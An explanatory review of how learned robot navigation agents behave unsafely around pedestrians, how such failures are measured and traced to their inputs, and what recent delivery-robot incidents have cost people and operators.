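# Unsafe behaviour of learned navigation agents around people, and how to trace it to the inputs that produced it

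## How a learned navigation agent works, and what it means to attribute a failure

A learned navigation agent is a robot or vehicle in which a trained neural network chooses some or all of the movements. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from data, so engineers don't have to write the driving rules by hand. Delivery robots, legged robots in offices and driverless cars can all work this way. These machines move among people, and sometimes one hits somebody, cuts across their path or stops in their way. Engineers then want an attribution, which is a claim about which camera images, laser scans or other inputs led to the failure, and what about those inputs mattered.

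### One control cycle in a corridor

In *NavG*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sent a wheeled robot down a corridor where a woman stood in its path. The robot steered left to go round her. When she suddenly stepped to her right, it steered right instead.

During those few seconds the robot repeated the same cycle many times. A lidar (a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction) and a camera provide readings, which together form the observation. Detection software picks out the people, and a tracker estimates where each one is and how fast they are walking. A neural network then receives a thinned-out laser scan, the previous scan, the people with their positions projected two steps ahead, candidate gaps to aim for, the goal and the last three commands. It outputs a wheel speed and a steering angle, which the motors carry out. The robot takes its next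 scan from a slightly different spot, and the woman may have moved too.

The policy is the function that turns observations into movements. In the broad sense, it includes the detector and the tracker, but many papers use the word only for the last network in the chain.

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned robot policy that runs ten times a second. Its inputs are a map of the walkable ground for ten metres in every direction, the position and velocity of up to twenty pedestrians, the goal and the previous command. Its outputs are a forward speed and a turning rate. In simulation the robot averaged 1.28 metres per second, so it covered about 13 centimetres between commands.

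Engineers call the cycle a closed loop because each movement changes what the agent observes next. A robot that drifts left has to choose its next movement using the view from further left. Software that labels photographs has no such loop, because a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph.

### Which parts are learned

In an end-to-end design, a single network turns sensor data into motor commands. The usual alternative is a pipeline with separate stages for perception (what is where), prediction (where people will be in a second or two) and planning (which way to move). Any of these stages may be a network or hand-written software. The two designs can overlap. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) describes a policy that was trained end-to-end but also took a route from a conventional planner as input.

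*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) studies two systems in which only one stage is learned. The first steers a simulated aircraft along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a wing camera image, and a one-line formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The second drives an indoor robot. A network uses a camera image to pick a point for the robot to head towards, and a conventional planner plots a smooth path to it.

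An investigator can check a pipeline's intermediate results, such as the estimated distance to the centreline, against the true values. An end-to-end network doesn't produce such results, at least not in known units.

Even so, a wrong intermediate result isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues list the usual errors in detecting people: missing a pedestrian, misjudging a speed, and mistaking an object for a person. They trained their policy with a mixture of accurate and faulty detectors, and it learned to compensate for some of the faults. When the detector missed a pedestrian who was too close to a wall, the raw laser scan still showed the person's rounded outline, and the robot kept clear.

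### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, a designer collects pairs of observations and expert commands and adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the expert's. Karnan and his collaborators used joysticks to steer two robots considerately around people on a Texas campus for 8.7 hours. Such data is uneven. In the labels for their 138 recordings, "with traffic" occurs 74 times, "overtaking" 14 times and "blind corner" six times. A considerate driver also seldom lets the robot get very close to anyone, so the recordings presumably contain very little about how to recover when it does.

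A policy trained to imitate an expert never copies it exactly. Small errors carry the robot to places the expert never visited, where its outputs are worse, and these carry it further off course. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) calls this the compounding error problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of it back to 1988. The first paper proves that for smooth, deterministic policies, the error in operation can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. This is a worst-case result about specially constructed systems, so it doesn't predict how a given robot will do. The paper also gives ways to avoid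 the problem, including demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 5 points and a collision costs 5. At every other step the reward is

r = 0.5 × (metres gained towards the goal) − 0.01 − (small penalties for reversing and for jerky turns).

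A policy trained by reinforcement learning acts for itself during training, so it gets into bad situations and practises recovering from them. On held-out walking videos, this policy reached its goal in 91.4% of episodes and hit a pedestrian in 4.4%. A policy that imitated the person carrying the camera reached its goal in 55.3% and hit a pedestrian in 32.1%. Compounding error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the recorded walkers' own paths, replayed with the robot's dimensions, counted as pedestrian collisions in 21% of episodes.

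Reinforcement learning for navigation is done without real people, because the robot would bump into them as it learned. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trains its policy among five simulated humans who follow a formula for pedestrian motion and cannot perceive the robot, so that the policy takes full responsibility for avoiding them. Wang and colleagues replay the tracks of real pedestrians from video, but these pedestrians don't react to the robot either. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of their policy on formula-driven pedestrians who do react. In a separate simulator, that version hit pedestrians in 39.4% of scenarios, against 13.8% for the version trained on replayed tracks. This is rather surprising, because the test pedestrians were also formula-driven and reacted to the robot. Wang and colleagues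 attribute the result to the variety of real human movement.

A policy can also learn from the reward to avoid encounters altogether. Zhang and colleagues found that exploration alone led to so many collisions that the robot often ended up standing still, so they added human demonstrations to get it moving. This can happen under the reward above because standing still for a full episode of 180 steps loses 1.8 points, while a single collision loses 5.

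Varying the amount of training video gives the best evidence that too few encounters with pedestrians in training do harm. The policy of Wang and colleagues hit pedestrians in 13.5% of episodes when trained on a quarter of the videos, 5.0% when trained on half, and 4.4% when trained on all of them. Collisions with fixed obstacles stayed low and showed no steady trend.

### Out-of-distribution input

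An out-of-distribution input is an observation unlike those the policy was trained on. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a humanoid robot collided only with obstacles unlike the solid, convex ones it had met in training. These included thin cardboard tubes hung at head height, which give the lidar very little surface to detect. Crowds can also be unfamiliar. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) compares policies for following one person through a crowd, and most of them hit people markedly more often when moved to a narrow, crowded setting. When Karnan tested a policy cloned from the campus recordings in staged head-on meetings, crossings and following, it matched human driving much less closely.

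The unfamiliar element can be a limit on the robot's own speed rather than something in view. Wang and colleagues' video-trained policy failed once in twenty trials on a real robot. The hardware limited the robot to 0.5 metres per second, well below the speeds the policy had mostly used in training, so it couldn't get out of an approaching person's way in time.

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data, whether or not a policy fails on it. That same policy had never encountered a pedestrian who reacts to a robot, yet it succeeded in the other nineteen trials. Conversely, the indoor robot that Chakraborty and Bansal examined drove into a wall in a building from the same collection of scanned buildings as its training images. An investigator who finds that an input was unusual still has to show that it contributed to the failure.

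### States, unsafe sets and the size of an error

Chakraborty and Bansal supply a notation that makes these ideas exact. With small changes it runs as follows:

- *x* is the state, the true situation: where the robot and the people are and how fast they are moving.
- *E* is the environment: the building, the lighting, the colour of the walls.
- *o* = *S*(*x*, *E*) is the observation that the sensors *S* deliver in that state and environment.
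- *u* = π(*o*) is the movement that the policy π chooses.
- *O* is the unsafe set, the collection of all undesired states.

Chakraborty and Bansal treat everything outside the robot as part of the environment, but people move from one cycle to the next, so it is easier to include them in the state. Humans must define *O*, the set of undesired states. In their real-robot trials, Wang and colleagues counted any approach within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian as a failure, which makes *O* the set of states where the robot is less than 0.3 metres from a pedestrian. If stopping in somebody's way is also undesired, the state has to include how long the robot has been standing there.

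The agent and its surroundings form a closed loop. The policy chooses a movement *u* = π(*S*(*x*, *E*)), *u* changes *x*, and the new *x* yields a new *o*. A closed-loop failure is a run that ends up inside *O*. Any policy is limited by its observations, because two different states can give the same one. For instance, an empty side passage can look the same as one with a child just behind the corner, and a policy that works from that observation alone must make the same movement in both.

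Whether an error matters depends on how far *x* is from *O*. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second and its heading is off by 5 degrees. If the error lasts for one cycle of a tenth of a second, it shifts the robot sideways by less than a centimetre, and the robot can correct its heading after the next observation. If the error lasts for three seconds, the shift is about 26 centimetres. That would not matter in an empty hall four metres wide. But if the robot was meant to pass a person at half a metre, the same network error would reduce the gap to 24 centimetres, which is inside the unsafe set.

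Being close to an obstacle can also make mistakes more likely. In Chakraborty and Bansal's indoor simulations, the robot began to turn away from a group of chairs but turned too little and hit them. That close to the chairs, the robot needed a very precise target point, but the chairs hid much of the camera's view. When the robot started further back, the network chose a better point and the robot reached its goal.

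### Four things that "what caused it?" can mean

A record of a collision does not establish its cause. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot hand that closes without securing a cup, which could have happened because the position estimate was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the movement was late. If a robot touches a pedestrian because its brakes responded slowly, studying its camera images will not reveal the cause.

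When a failure involves the learned part of the agent, people who ask for the cause may want any of four different things. These are easy to tell apart in the runway study by Chakraborty and Bansal, although no person was in danger in it. From one starting position, in simulated morning light, the aircraft steered off the runway.

Attributing a failure involves deciding which moment to examine. The aircraft left the runway after a series of steering commands, and there was a last point in that series when a different command would have kept it on. An investigator finds that point by changing the command at one time and letting the rest of the run play out. In a corridor, that point may come well before the robot gets near the person.

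**Which part of the observation caused the failure?** The images contained a painted strip at the side of the runway, and the network produced estimates as if the strip were the centreline. When the researchers covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its task. Heatmaps address the same question by marking the regions of an image that influenced an output.

To find which condition of the environment caused the failure, we change *E* and keep the starting state the same. At night the aircraft succeeded from the same position, because the strip was too dark to mislead the network. Daylight is still a poor general explanation, because from a position further along the runway the aircraft succeeded in the morning and failed at night, when the centreline was hard to see.

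**Which gap in the training?** The hardest of the four questions to settle is why the network had the weakness in the first place. The indoor robot that drove into a wall chose a sensible direction once the researchers had recoloured that wall to match another one, so the colour mattered. Why the network treated that colour as open floor remains unknown. To check whether missing training images were the cause, somebody would have to retrain the network with such images and repeat the test.

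These answers can all be true of the same failure, which may involve a decisive moment, a misleading patch of paint, an unlucky time of day and a gap in the agent's training data. It is a mistake to present evidence for one answer as evidence for another, for example by using a bright region on a heatmap to claim that the training data lacked something.

Legal blame is separate from technical attribution. A court considers who owed the injured person a duty, whether they met it, and how local law assigns liability. A technical attribution may serve as evidence, but knowing that a painted strip caused the network's error doesn't settle whether liability falls on the company that trained it, the operator who chose to run it that morning, or whoever painted the strip. Some liability rules hold a party responsible even if no one finds the technical cause.

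## Kinds of unsafe behaviour around people and how they are measured

An investigator first has to say what the robot did wrong, because a measurement that picks up one kind of misbehaviour can be blind to another. A working classification has seven kinds:

- contact with a person, or with something a person depends on, such as a ladder
- passing too close without touching
- cutting across somebody's path, or following them
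- freezing and blocking the way
- hesitation that people cannot read
- breaking a traffic rule
- indirect harm, where somebody gets hurt while avoiding the robot

The kinds overlap, and a single encounter can involve several of them within half a minute.

### Two cleaning robots in an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) followed two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, around a large European airport during normal working hours. They recorded six hours of video in three public areas, mostly with handheld cameras. From this they picked out 40 episodes, transcribed 22 short clips from those episodes and analysed each clip moment by moment, noting who moved, when, and how the others responded. They chose the clips for what each illustrated, so the study doesn't show how often such things happen. They also observed the robots from the outside,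 so the study provides evidence of how the robots' behaviour affects people, but not that a neural network produced it.

The robots mostly avoided collisions, but they often got in people's way. One was sweeping in front of a closed gate when a plane began to unload. It drove into the stream of passengers and got stuck behind a luggage trolley, and a supervisor had to drive it away manually. At a café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, wiggled from side to side and went round the far end, where the third person had to step out of its way. Outside the toilets, a robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors, drove between a couple and their bags, then stopped in front of the door.

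In a fourth episode, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child, and they all stopped too. The robot would probably have been out of their way in time if it had kept going. After a few seconds the people began to walk around it, but at almost the same moment it moved into the path of the mother and child. The mother pulled her child along, nearly at a run, to get past.

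Brown and colleagues argue that these problems matter even though the delays were short, people coped, and the airport counted the robots as a success. They say that small frustrations add up as robots become more common, and that the cleaners were doing a lot of unnoticed work to keep the robots out of trouble.

### Contact

The usual measure of contact is the collision rate, the share of runs in which the robot hits a person. If it counts only contact with people's bodies, it misses other dangerous collisions, such as hitting a ladder that someone is standing on. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared six navigation methods on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In one staged scene, a person stood on a ladder wiping a glass wall, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning to keep out of people's intended paths steered the robot into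 the ladder.

A robot can also have a low collision rate because pedestrians avoid it. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) simulated a robot that drove straight through a crowd of twenty pedestrians, in a square ten metres across, without reacting to anyone. The pedestrians typically did about 99% of the avoiding, by the measure described at the end of this section.

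### Passing too close, and what ViNT did around a ladder

Personal space is the area around a person that others normally keep out of. Researchers set its boundary at very different distances. Fang and colleagues count a violation when the robot comes within 0.25 metres of someone, while Probst and colleagues set the boundary at about one metre. Brown and colleagues point out that the right distance varies with culture and situation, and that people accept others coming closer in a narrow passage.

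Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the robot and a person during an encounter. Because it comes from a single instant, it can't distinguish a robot that passes quickly from one that lingers, whereas the share of time spent in personal space can. Neither measure accounts for what the person is doing, which matters a great deal in the comparison by Fang and colleagues.

They staged four scenes: the worker on the ladder, two people talking as they walked, a person photographing another, and a queue at a vending machine. In each, they marked a social zone that a considerate robot should stay out of. Around the ladder, this was a square with sides of 1.8 metres, in case the worker fell. In the other scenes, it was the area between the people involved. The goal lay straight ahead of the robot's starting point, so the direct route often crossed the social zone.

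One of the six methods was ViNT, a neural network for camera-based navigation. Its training data included SCAND, the recordings of considerate driving that Karnan and his collaborators made on a Texas campus, along with other large datasets, but it still often drove straight at the goal. In the ladder scene it spent an average of 12.32 seconds inside the zone, out of a journey of about 46 seconds. At the worst moment the robot's entire footprint was inside, covering 16.97% of the zone (0.55 of 3.24 square metres). The personal-space measure recorded no violation because the robot never came within 0.25 metres of a person, even though it had entered the area where the worker might land.

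ViNT also entered the zones between the talkers and between the photographer and the subject. In the queue scene it scored zero seconds, but only because it had turned left and got stuck against a wall.

Time in a social zone can also mislead as a measure of safety. The planner that hit the ladder spent 5.65 seconds in the ladder zone, less than half of ViNT's time, so this measure ranks it above ViNT, which didn't collide. Fang and colleagues' own system stayed out of every zone, but they designed the scenes and ran each method only three times per scene, so the ranking of the six methods is tentative. The result for ViNT still clearly shows that training on considerate driving doesn't guarantee considerate driving, though it doesn't show why the training failed to carry over.

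### Cutting across and following

The airport robot set off across the path of the mother and child, then turned slightly towards them as they hurried away. The standard measure of this kind of behaviour is time to collision, the number of seconds until two bodies would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. When they are heading straight for each other, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A robot 3 metres from a person and closing at 1.5 metres per second is 2 seconds from a collision.

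Time to collision works for crossing paths but not for following. If a robot trails someone at half a metre and matches their speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision stays infinite, however uneasy the person becomes.

Cutting through a group can go unnoticed in the same way. The airport robot that headed for a gap in the queue may not have been on a collision course with anyone. If a planner treats the three customers as separate obstacles, nothing makes it avoid the space between them.

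### Freezing and blocking the way

A robot may stop because its planner has ruled out every movement. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) defines it as a situation in which the collision-avoidance software finds that all possible velocities may lead to a collision, so the robot halts or oscillates indefinitely. It comes about as follows:

1. The robot detects the people nearby and predicts where each of them could be over the next few seconds. People may turn or speed up, so the region for each person grows as the prediction reaches further ahead.
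2. The planner adds a safety margin around each region.
3. It discards every movement that would take the robot into one of these enlarged regions.
4. In a thin crowd, some movements survive. In a dense crowd the regions join up and none do, so the robot stops.
5. More people arrive, and the next control cycle gives the same result.

Wider margins make this worse because the forbidden area grows with the square of the distance. Suppose people are scattered at random over a floor, with ρ people per square metre, and the planner keeps the robot's centre at least *r* metres from each of them. The forbidden share of the floor is then

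1 − e^(−πρr²).

With one person for every five square metres, a robot that must stay at least half a metre from everyone is kept off about 15% of the floor. This rises to 47% at one metre and 76% at one and a half metres. At that largest distance, the remaining floor is mostly separate pockets, so the robot could stand safely in one but couldn't reach the next.

In *Beyond Omakase*, a study of guide robots for blind people, Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) describe the same mechanism and call the problem ongoing. They note that robots stop even when there is a path they could have taken.

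Better prediction would shrink the regions in the first step, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that this isn't enough to prevent freezing. The robot could still freeze even if it knew exactly where each person was going to walk, because its planner would have no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and often a gap opens only when somebody starts to move into it. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed doesn't account for this, so the robot waits for a gap that won't open until it moves.

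People may not cooperate with a robot that relies on their help, and when they do, they are doing the robot's work. *Frozone* therefore aims to reduce freezing without assuming that people will help, at densities of up to one person per square metre, and acknowledges that it can't eliminate freezing above a certain density. *L2B* (2020) instead relies on cooperation by letting the robot ask pedestrians to clear a path. It reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning freeze too. A learned policy can freeze without an explicit list of forbidden movements because, as the previous section showed, standing still can lose less reward than risking a collision.

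Researchers can measure blocking by the delay imposed on people, which is how much longer someone takes to cover a distance than they would at their normal walking speed. Many studies report the robot's own travel time instead, which is a poor substitute because a robot can save time by making others wait. Social-zone time doesn't help much either. In Fang and colleagues' walking scene, one method used a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) to score the robot's next movement. The robot stopped and rotated in front of a pedestrian, but its social-zone time was zero, the best possible score, because it never entered the zone between the two talkers.

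### Getting stuck in simulated homes

Robots also get stuck where there is no crowd. *LIVIN* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark consisting of detailed digital copies of thirty lived-in homes. It tested three systems, each steering a simulated humanoid robot along 45 routes by following written directions. Each system made 135 runs, three per route. A run succeeded if the system gave a stop command within one metre of the destination.

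GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, succeeded in 41.48% of runs. OmniNav and DualVLN, which are specialised navigation networks, succeeded in 6.67% and 4.44%. Xu and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four categories. Converted from percentages into numbers of runs, their results are:

| System | Failed runs | Unrecovered blockage | Fall | Goal-completion mismatch | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
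| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 1 | 14 | 61 | 3 |
| OmniNav | 126 | 87 | 3 | 19 | 17 |
| DualVLN | 129 | 19 | 0 | 92 | 18 |

In an unrecovered blockage, the robot gets stuck and never gets free. OmniNav often failed this way, repeating nearly the same movement against an obstacle. Goal-completion mismatch covers runs that ended in the wrong place. On average, GPT-6 Astra's failed runs ended 3.15 metres from the goal and DualVLN's ended 6.22 metres away, so GPT-6 Astra more often got close but misjudged where to stop. "Other" includes stalling and turning round and round.

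These homes have no people in them, so the categories describe how a task failed but not who might have been hurt. A fall is much more serious if there is a toddler on the floor. The categories also leave out collisions in successful runs. GPT-6 Astra's robot averaged 55 collisions per run with walls, furniture and other objects, and a run that ended in the right place counted as a success regardless of collisions.

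### Hesitation that people cannot read

When the airport robot halted in front of the two pairs of pedestrians, they couldn't tell whether it was giving way or had broken down. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a name first used for the same behaviour in self-driving cars. The stop itself may be harmless, but it becomes a problem when people act on one interpretation and the robot then does something else.

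The delay measure can miss this. In *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), 42 employees of a Toyota company walked down a mock-up apartment corridor towards a delivery robot with a learned person detector and a conventional planner. The robot either held its course, stopped 1.2 metres from the person, slowed down at that distance, or moved to the side of the corridor when the person was still 8 metres away. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the early sideways move significantly safer and smoother than the other three behaviours. Their travel times, compared with their normal walking speed, did not differ significantly between the four behaviours.

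Questionnaires do pick up the difference, but an average rating can make disagreement look like mild indifference. When the same robot met people at a blind corner, participants showed no clear overall preference among its behaviours. Many barely noticed which behaviour they were getting. Among those who did, some wanted a visible sign that the robot had detected them, and others wanted it to carry on without reacting.

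### Traffic rules and indirect harm

Collision rate and minimum distance to people don't capture some rule violations, such as a driverless car running a red light on an empty street. The natural measure for these is the number of violations per kilometre or per hour, but this depends on having a list of rules to check against. The cleaning robot that drove at the airport café queue broke a rule that everyone there knew but that no traffic law contains. Some rules also vary by place. The robot in the corridor study moved to the left because that is the customary side in Japan, but in many other countries the same movement would put it in people's way.

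Indirect harm is the hardest kind to find in a robot's records. If the child at the airport had tripped while being pulled along, the robot's log would show a pedestrian passing in front of it and no contact. *Tangles* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a study of road incidents involving horses, in which 44.5% of the injuries came from incidents where nothing struck the horse. That percentage shouldn't be applied to robots, because horses bolt and pedestrians generally don't, but it shows how many injuries a record of impacts can leave out. Counting these injuries requires finding out what happened to people after the robot had gone. A partial substitute is to measure how much people had to change their movements to stay clear of the robot.

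### Responsibility and Engagement

Probst and colleagues turned that idea into two measures for conflicts, which are situations where two parties are on course to come too close. Responsibility is the share of a conflict that each party resolved, and Engagement is the share that each party caused or worsened. Responsibility here is purely causal, and a high score is usually good.

The calculation starts by asking how close the two would get if both kept their current velocity. With **p** as the position of one relative to the other, and **v** as their relative velocity, the predicted closest distance is

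*d* = |**p** × **v**| / |**v**|.

Probst and colleagues treat each party as a circle, with radii *r*₁ and *r*₂. The conflict potential is

*P* = max(0, 1 − *d* / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)).

*P* equals 1 when the two are heading straight for each other and 0 when they would just miss. Two people 100 metres apart can be on a collision course and have no reason to react, so the formula multiplies *P* by a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the twelve seconds before their closest approach. The product is the conflict *C*.

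At each time step, the method compares the actual conflict with the conflict that would have occurred if one party had kept its previous velocity while the other moved as it did. If the robot's change in velocity lowered the conflict, the difference counts towards its Responsibility, and if it raised the conflict, the difference counts towards its Engagement. The method then sums each set of differences and divides it by the total conflict during the encounter.

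When two people walk straight towards each other, the conflict grows even if neither changes anything, and any conflict left at the closest approach goes away only because they then move apart. The method assigns both changes to "time" rather than to either party. The Responsibility shares of robot, person and time add up to 100%, as do the Engagement shares. In a simulated head-on meeting where neither party reacted, the two collided and time got 100% of the Responsibility. When both reacted in the same way, each got 50%.

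Overtaking shows why the choice of radius matters. A simulated woman walks at 0.5 metres per second, and a robot approaches from behind at 1 metre per second. She can't see it and doesn't react. The robot swerves round her and drives on.

Probst and colleagues first set both radii to 0.5 metres, so a conflict exists only if the two bodies would touch, with their centres within 1 metre of each other. The robot's swerve removes this whole conflict, so its Responsibility is 100%.

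They then scored the same overtaking manoeuvre with both radii set to 1 metre, so that a conflict occurs whenever the centres would come within 2 metres of each other, leaving less than a metre between the bodies. Suppose the swerve has increased the predicted closest distance to 1.3 metres. The conflict potential is then zero with the small radii but 1 − 1.3/2 = 0.35 with the large ones, because the robot would clear Alice's body but still enter her personal space. Over the whole manoeuvre, the robot's Responsibility is 64%. The other 36% is attributed to time, because that part of the conflict remained when the robot drew level with her and disappeared only as it drove away. The robot's Engagement is zero with either set of radii because it never turned towards her.

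The 64% is a share of the conflict resolved. It doesn't mean that the robot kept 64% of the proper distance or respected her space 64% of the time.

Engagement is useful when a robot resolves one conflict by creating another. In a second simulation, Alice and a man, Bob, walked towards the robot together. When the robot went between them, it swerved away from Alice and towards Bob, and scored 56% for Engagement with him. Bob then did 75% of the work of resolving that conflict. When the robot went round the pair on Alice's side, it had no conflict with Bob. When it went round on Bob's side, it came into conflict with both of them, but its Engagement with Bob was only 20%. The airport robot's halt in front of the pedestrians would presumably also count as Engagement if it would have cleared them by continuing to move.

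What counts as a good score depends on the situation. Alice's Responsibility of zero in the overtaking example is reasonable because she was approached from behind, but a robot that scored zero in a head-on meeting would be behaving badly. The method also assumes that, left alone, everyone would walk in a straight line at a steady speed, so it suits open spaces better than winding corridors. Because the weight rises towards the closest approach, an early reaction gets less credit than a late one, which conflicts with what people preferred in the corridor study, where they favoured the robot that moved aside at 8 metres.

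In Probst and colleagues' own simulations, two agents ended up side by side, each blocking the other and gradually slowing down. The method wrongly scored both as substantially reducing the conflict, though it stayed nearly the same. This happened because the method considers only one agent's change at a time.

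## What the failures cost

When a robot behaves unsafely, it harms the people it hits, the owners of whatever it breaks, the people who can't get past it and the company that runs it. The best public evidence comes from delivery robots on American pavements, because they work among pedestrians every day and their accidents reach newspapers and courts. These robots are wheeled boxes, about waist-high, that carry takeaway food at up to about 5 miles per hour.

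Many of these robots are partly under human control. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the two companies operating in Chicago, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, both employ remote operators who monitor the robots and help steer them. If a person was steering when a robot hit somebody, the accident is not evidence about how a learned policy behaves.

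### People who were struck

On 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, walked behind a Starship Technologies delivery robot that had just passed her. The robot reversed and knocked her down. Two cameras recorded the collision. Van Buhler (2023), the university police officer who attended, saw a fresh cut about ten centimetres long on her arm, noted that she had back pain and trouble walking, and recorded no crime.

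The robot reversed three times. The first time, it backed up as a car tried to enter the parking garage, and nobody was hurt. The second time, it hit Perez. It then drove forward a few feet and backed towards her again as she lay on the ground. The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes* (2024) reports that the robot hit her again, but the police analyst who reviewed the footage wrote that it stopped before reaching her.

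In 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024), a Starship spokesperson said the robot touched a pedestrian at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle. That fits the first reversal better than the second. Van Buhler wrote that when the robot struck Perez, no vehicle was trying to enter and nothing else appeared to be in front of it. The robot may have detected a car that wasn't there, or somebody may have told it to reverse, but footage from outside the robot can't show which.

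Perez sued Starship in 2026. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that, according to her lawyers, she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* says she claims that the software and sensors were defective, and that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship disputes liability. The Serbian tabloid Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene* reports that the company's lawyers argue Perez contributed to her own injuries and some of her health problems predated the incident. It also reports that the first hearing is due in February 2027.

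Van Buhler did not record who or what was controlling the robot. Starship has said that a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots, but that assistant isn't necessarily driving them. Unless the control records become public, the case is evidence of what a reversing robot can do to a person, but not of how a learned policy behaves.

The second serious case happened in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 22 October 2025, when Conor Shannon, 32, hit an Avride delivery robot while cycling home. In the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026), he says the robot suddenly darted into the bike lane. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, which had not fully healed more than six months later. A bystander told News 12 that she saw the robot pull into the street directly into his path. Avride confirms an incident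 with a cyclist but won't comment further. As of July 2026, Shannon was still planning to sue, according to Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026).

The collision is established, and a witness supports Shannon's account of how it happened, but the cause is unknown. Avride says its robots don't need continuous oversight, which makes a human driver less likely than in the Arizona case, though nobody outside the company can rule one out. Shannon also says the robot tried to flee, but it would look much the same if the robot had resumed its delivery because its software didn't treat the crash as a reason to stay.

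In a similar claim, a cyclist in Texas is seeking $250,000 from Avride over a September 2024 collision in which a robot allegedly failed to give way at a junction, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025).

### Broken glass

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco robot broke another shelter a few miles away. Nobody was hurt. Both companies agreed to pay for the repairs, but neither has published the amount.

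The companies gave quite different explanations for the two similar-looking crashes. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told reporters that three sensors failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, said that dull light had made the glass difficult to detect, and that a remote operator had then decided to drive through the shelter to get round one of its posts. He added that this "was not a sensor malfunction". The operator's decision means that the Coco crash can't count as evidence against a learned policy.

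Even the Serve crash may not be evidence of a fault in the network that chose the movements. If the glass did not show up in the sensor readings, the network received the same observation as it would have on an open pavement.

Owners of damaged property may also struggle to show what happened. In 2020 a Starship robot hit a woman's car and caused $2,600 of damage. The Verge reports that she couldn't get the video from the company.

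### People who cannot step off the kerb

A robot that stops in the middle of the pavement delays most pedestrians by a second or two, but someone in a wheelchair may have to go back to the last dropped kerb and continue along the road in traffic.

Obstruction seems to be a far more common problem than collisions. Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, started a petition to pause the city's robot programme and added a form for reporting incidents. CBS News reported that obstruction was the biggest theme in the responses, including robots stopping on pavements and crossings, and that it affected people using wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, among others. Complaints have continued, and CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) covers residents' frustration in September 2026 at robots clustering on the pavement.

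The blog Failure First describes how a Serve robot blocked someone on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood in September 2025. The pavement was too narrow to pass and the kerb too high to drive off. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center cites a television report from the same month about a collision between a delivery robot and a West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy. It isn't clear whether this was the same encounter.

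Nobody appears to have quantified this cost. It rarely leads to a medical bill or an insurance claim, so the usual ways of adding up damage leave it out.

### What operators lose

Operators pay for repairs and claims, and sometimes they lose a machine. In January 2026 a Coco robot stopped on a railway line in Miami and a train destroyed it, according to ZDNet Korea. An attorney told KYMA that Arizona requires at least $100,000 of insurance on each robot. The Austin cyclist's claim is two and a half times that, though Texas has its own rules.

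Losing permission to operate could cost much more. A 2020 Pennsylvania law requires companies to report incidents to the state transport department within 24 hours. The department can suspend a company for breaking the reporting rules and revoke its authorisation if its robots can't operate safely. In Chicago, about 100 robots run under a pilot programme that will lapse in May 2027 unless the city council acts. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) reports that one council member, Daniel La Spata, has refused to let the companies expand in his ward.

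The broken shelters are only one reason for the restrictions. ZDNet Korea reports that La Spata proposed in February, a month before the crashes, to ban the robots from his ward, and that more than 80% of residents in a survey opposed them. Opponents also object to cameras in public places and to competition with human couriers. It's hard to say how much unsafe behaviour contributed to the restrictions.

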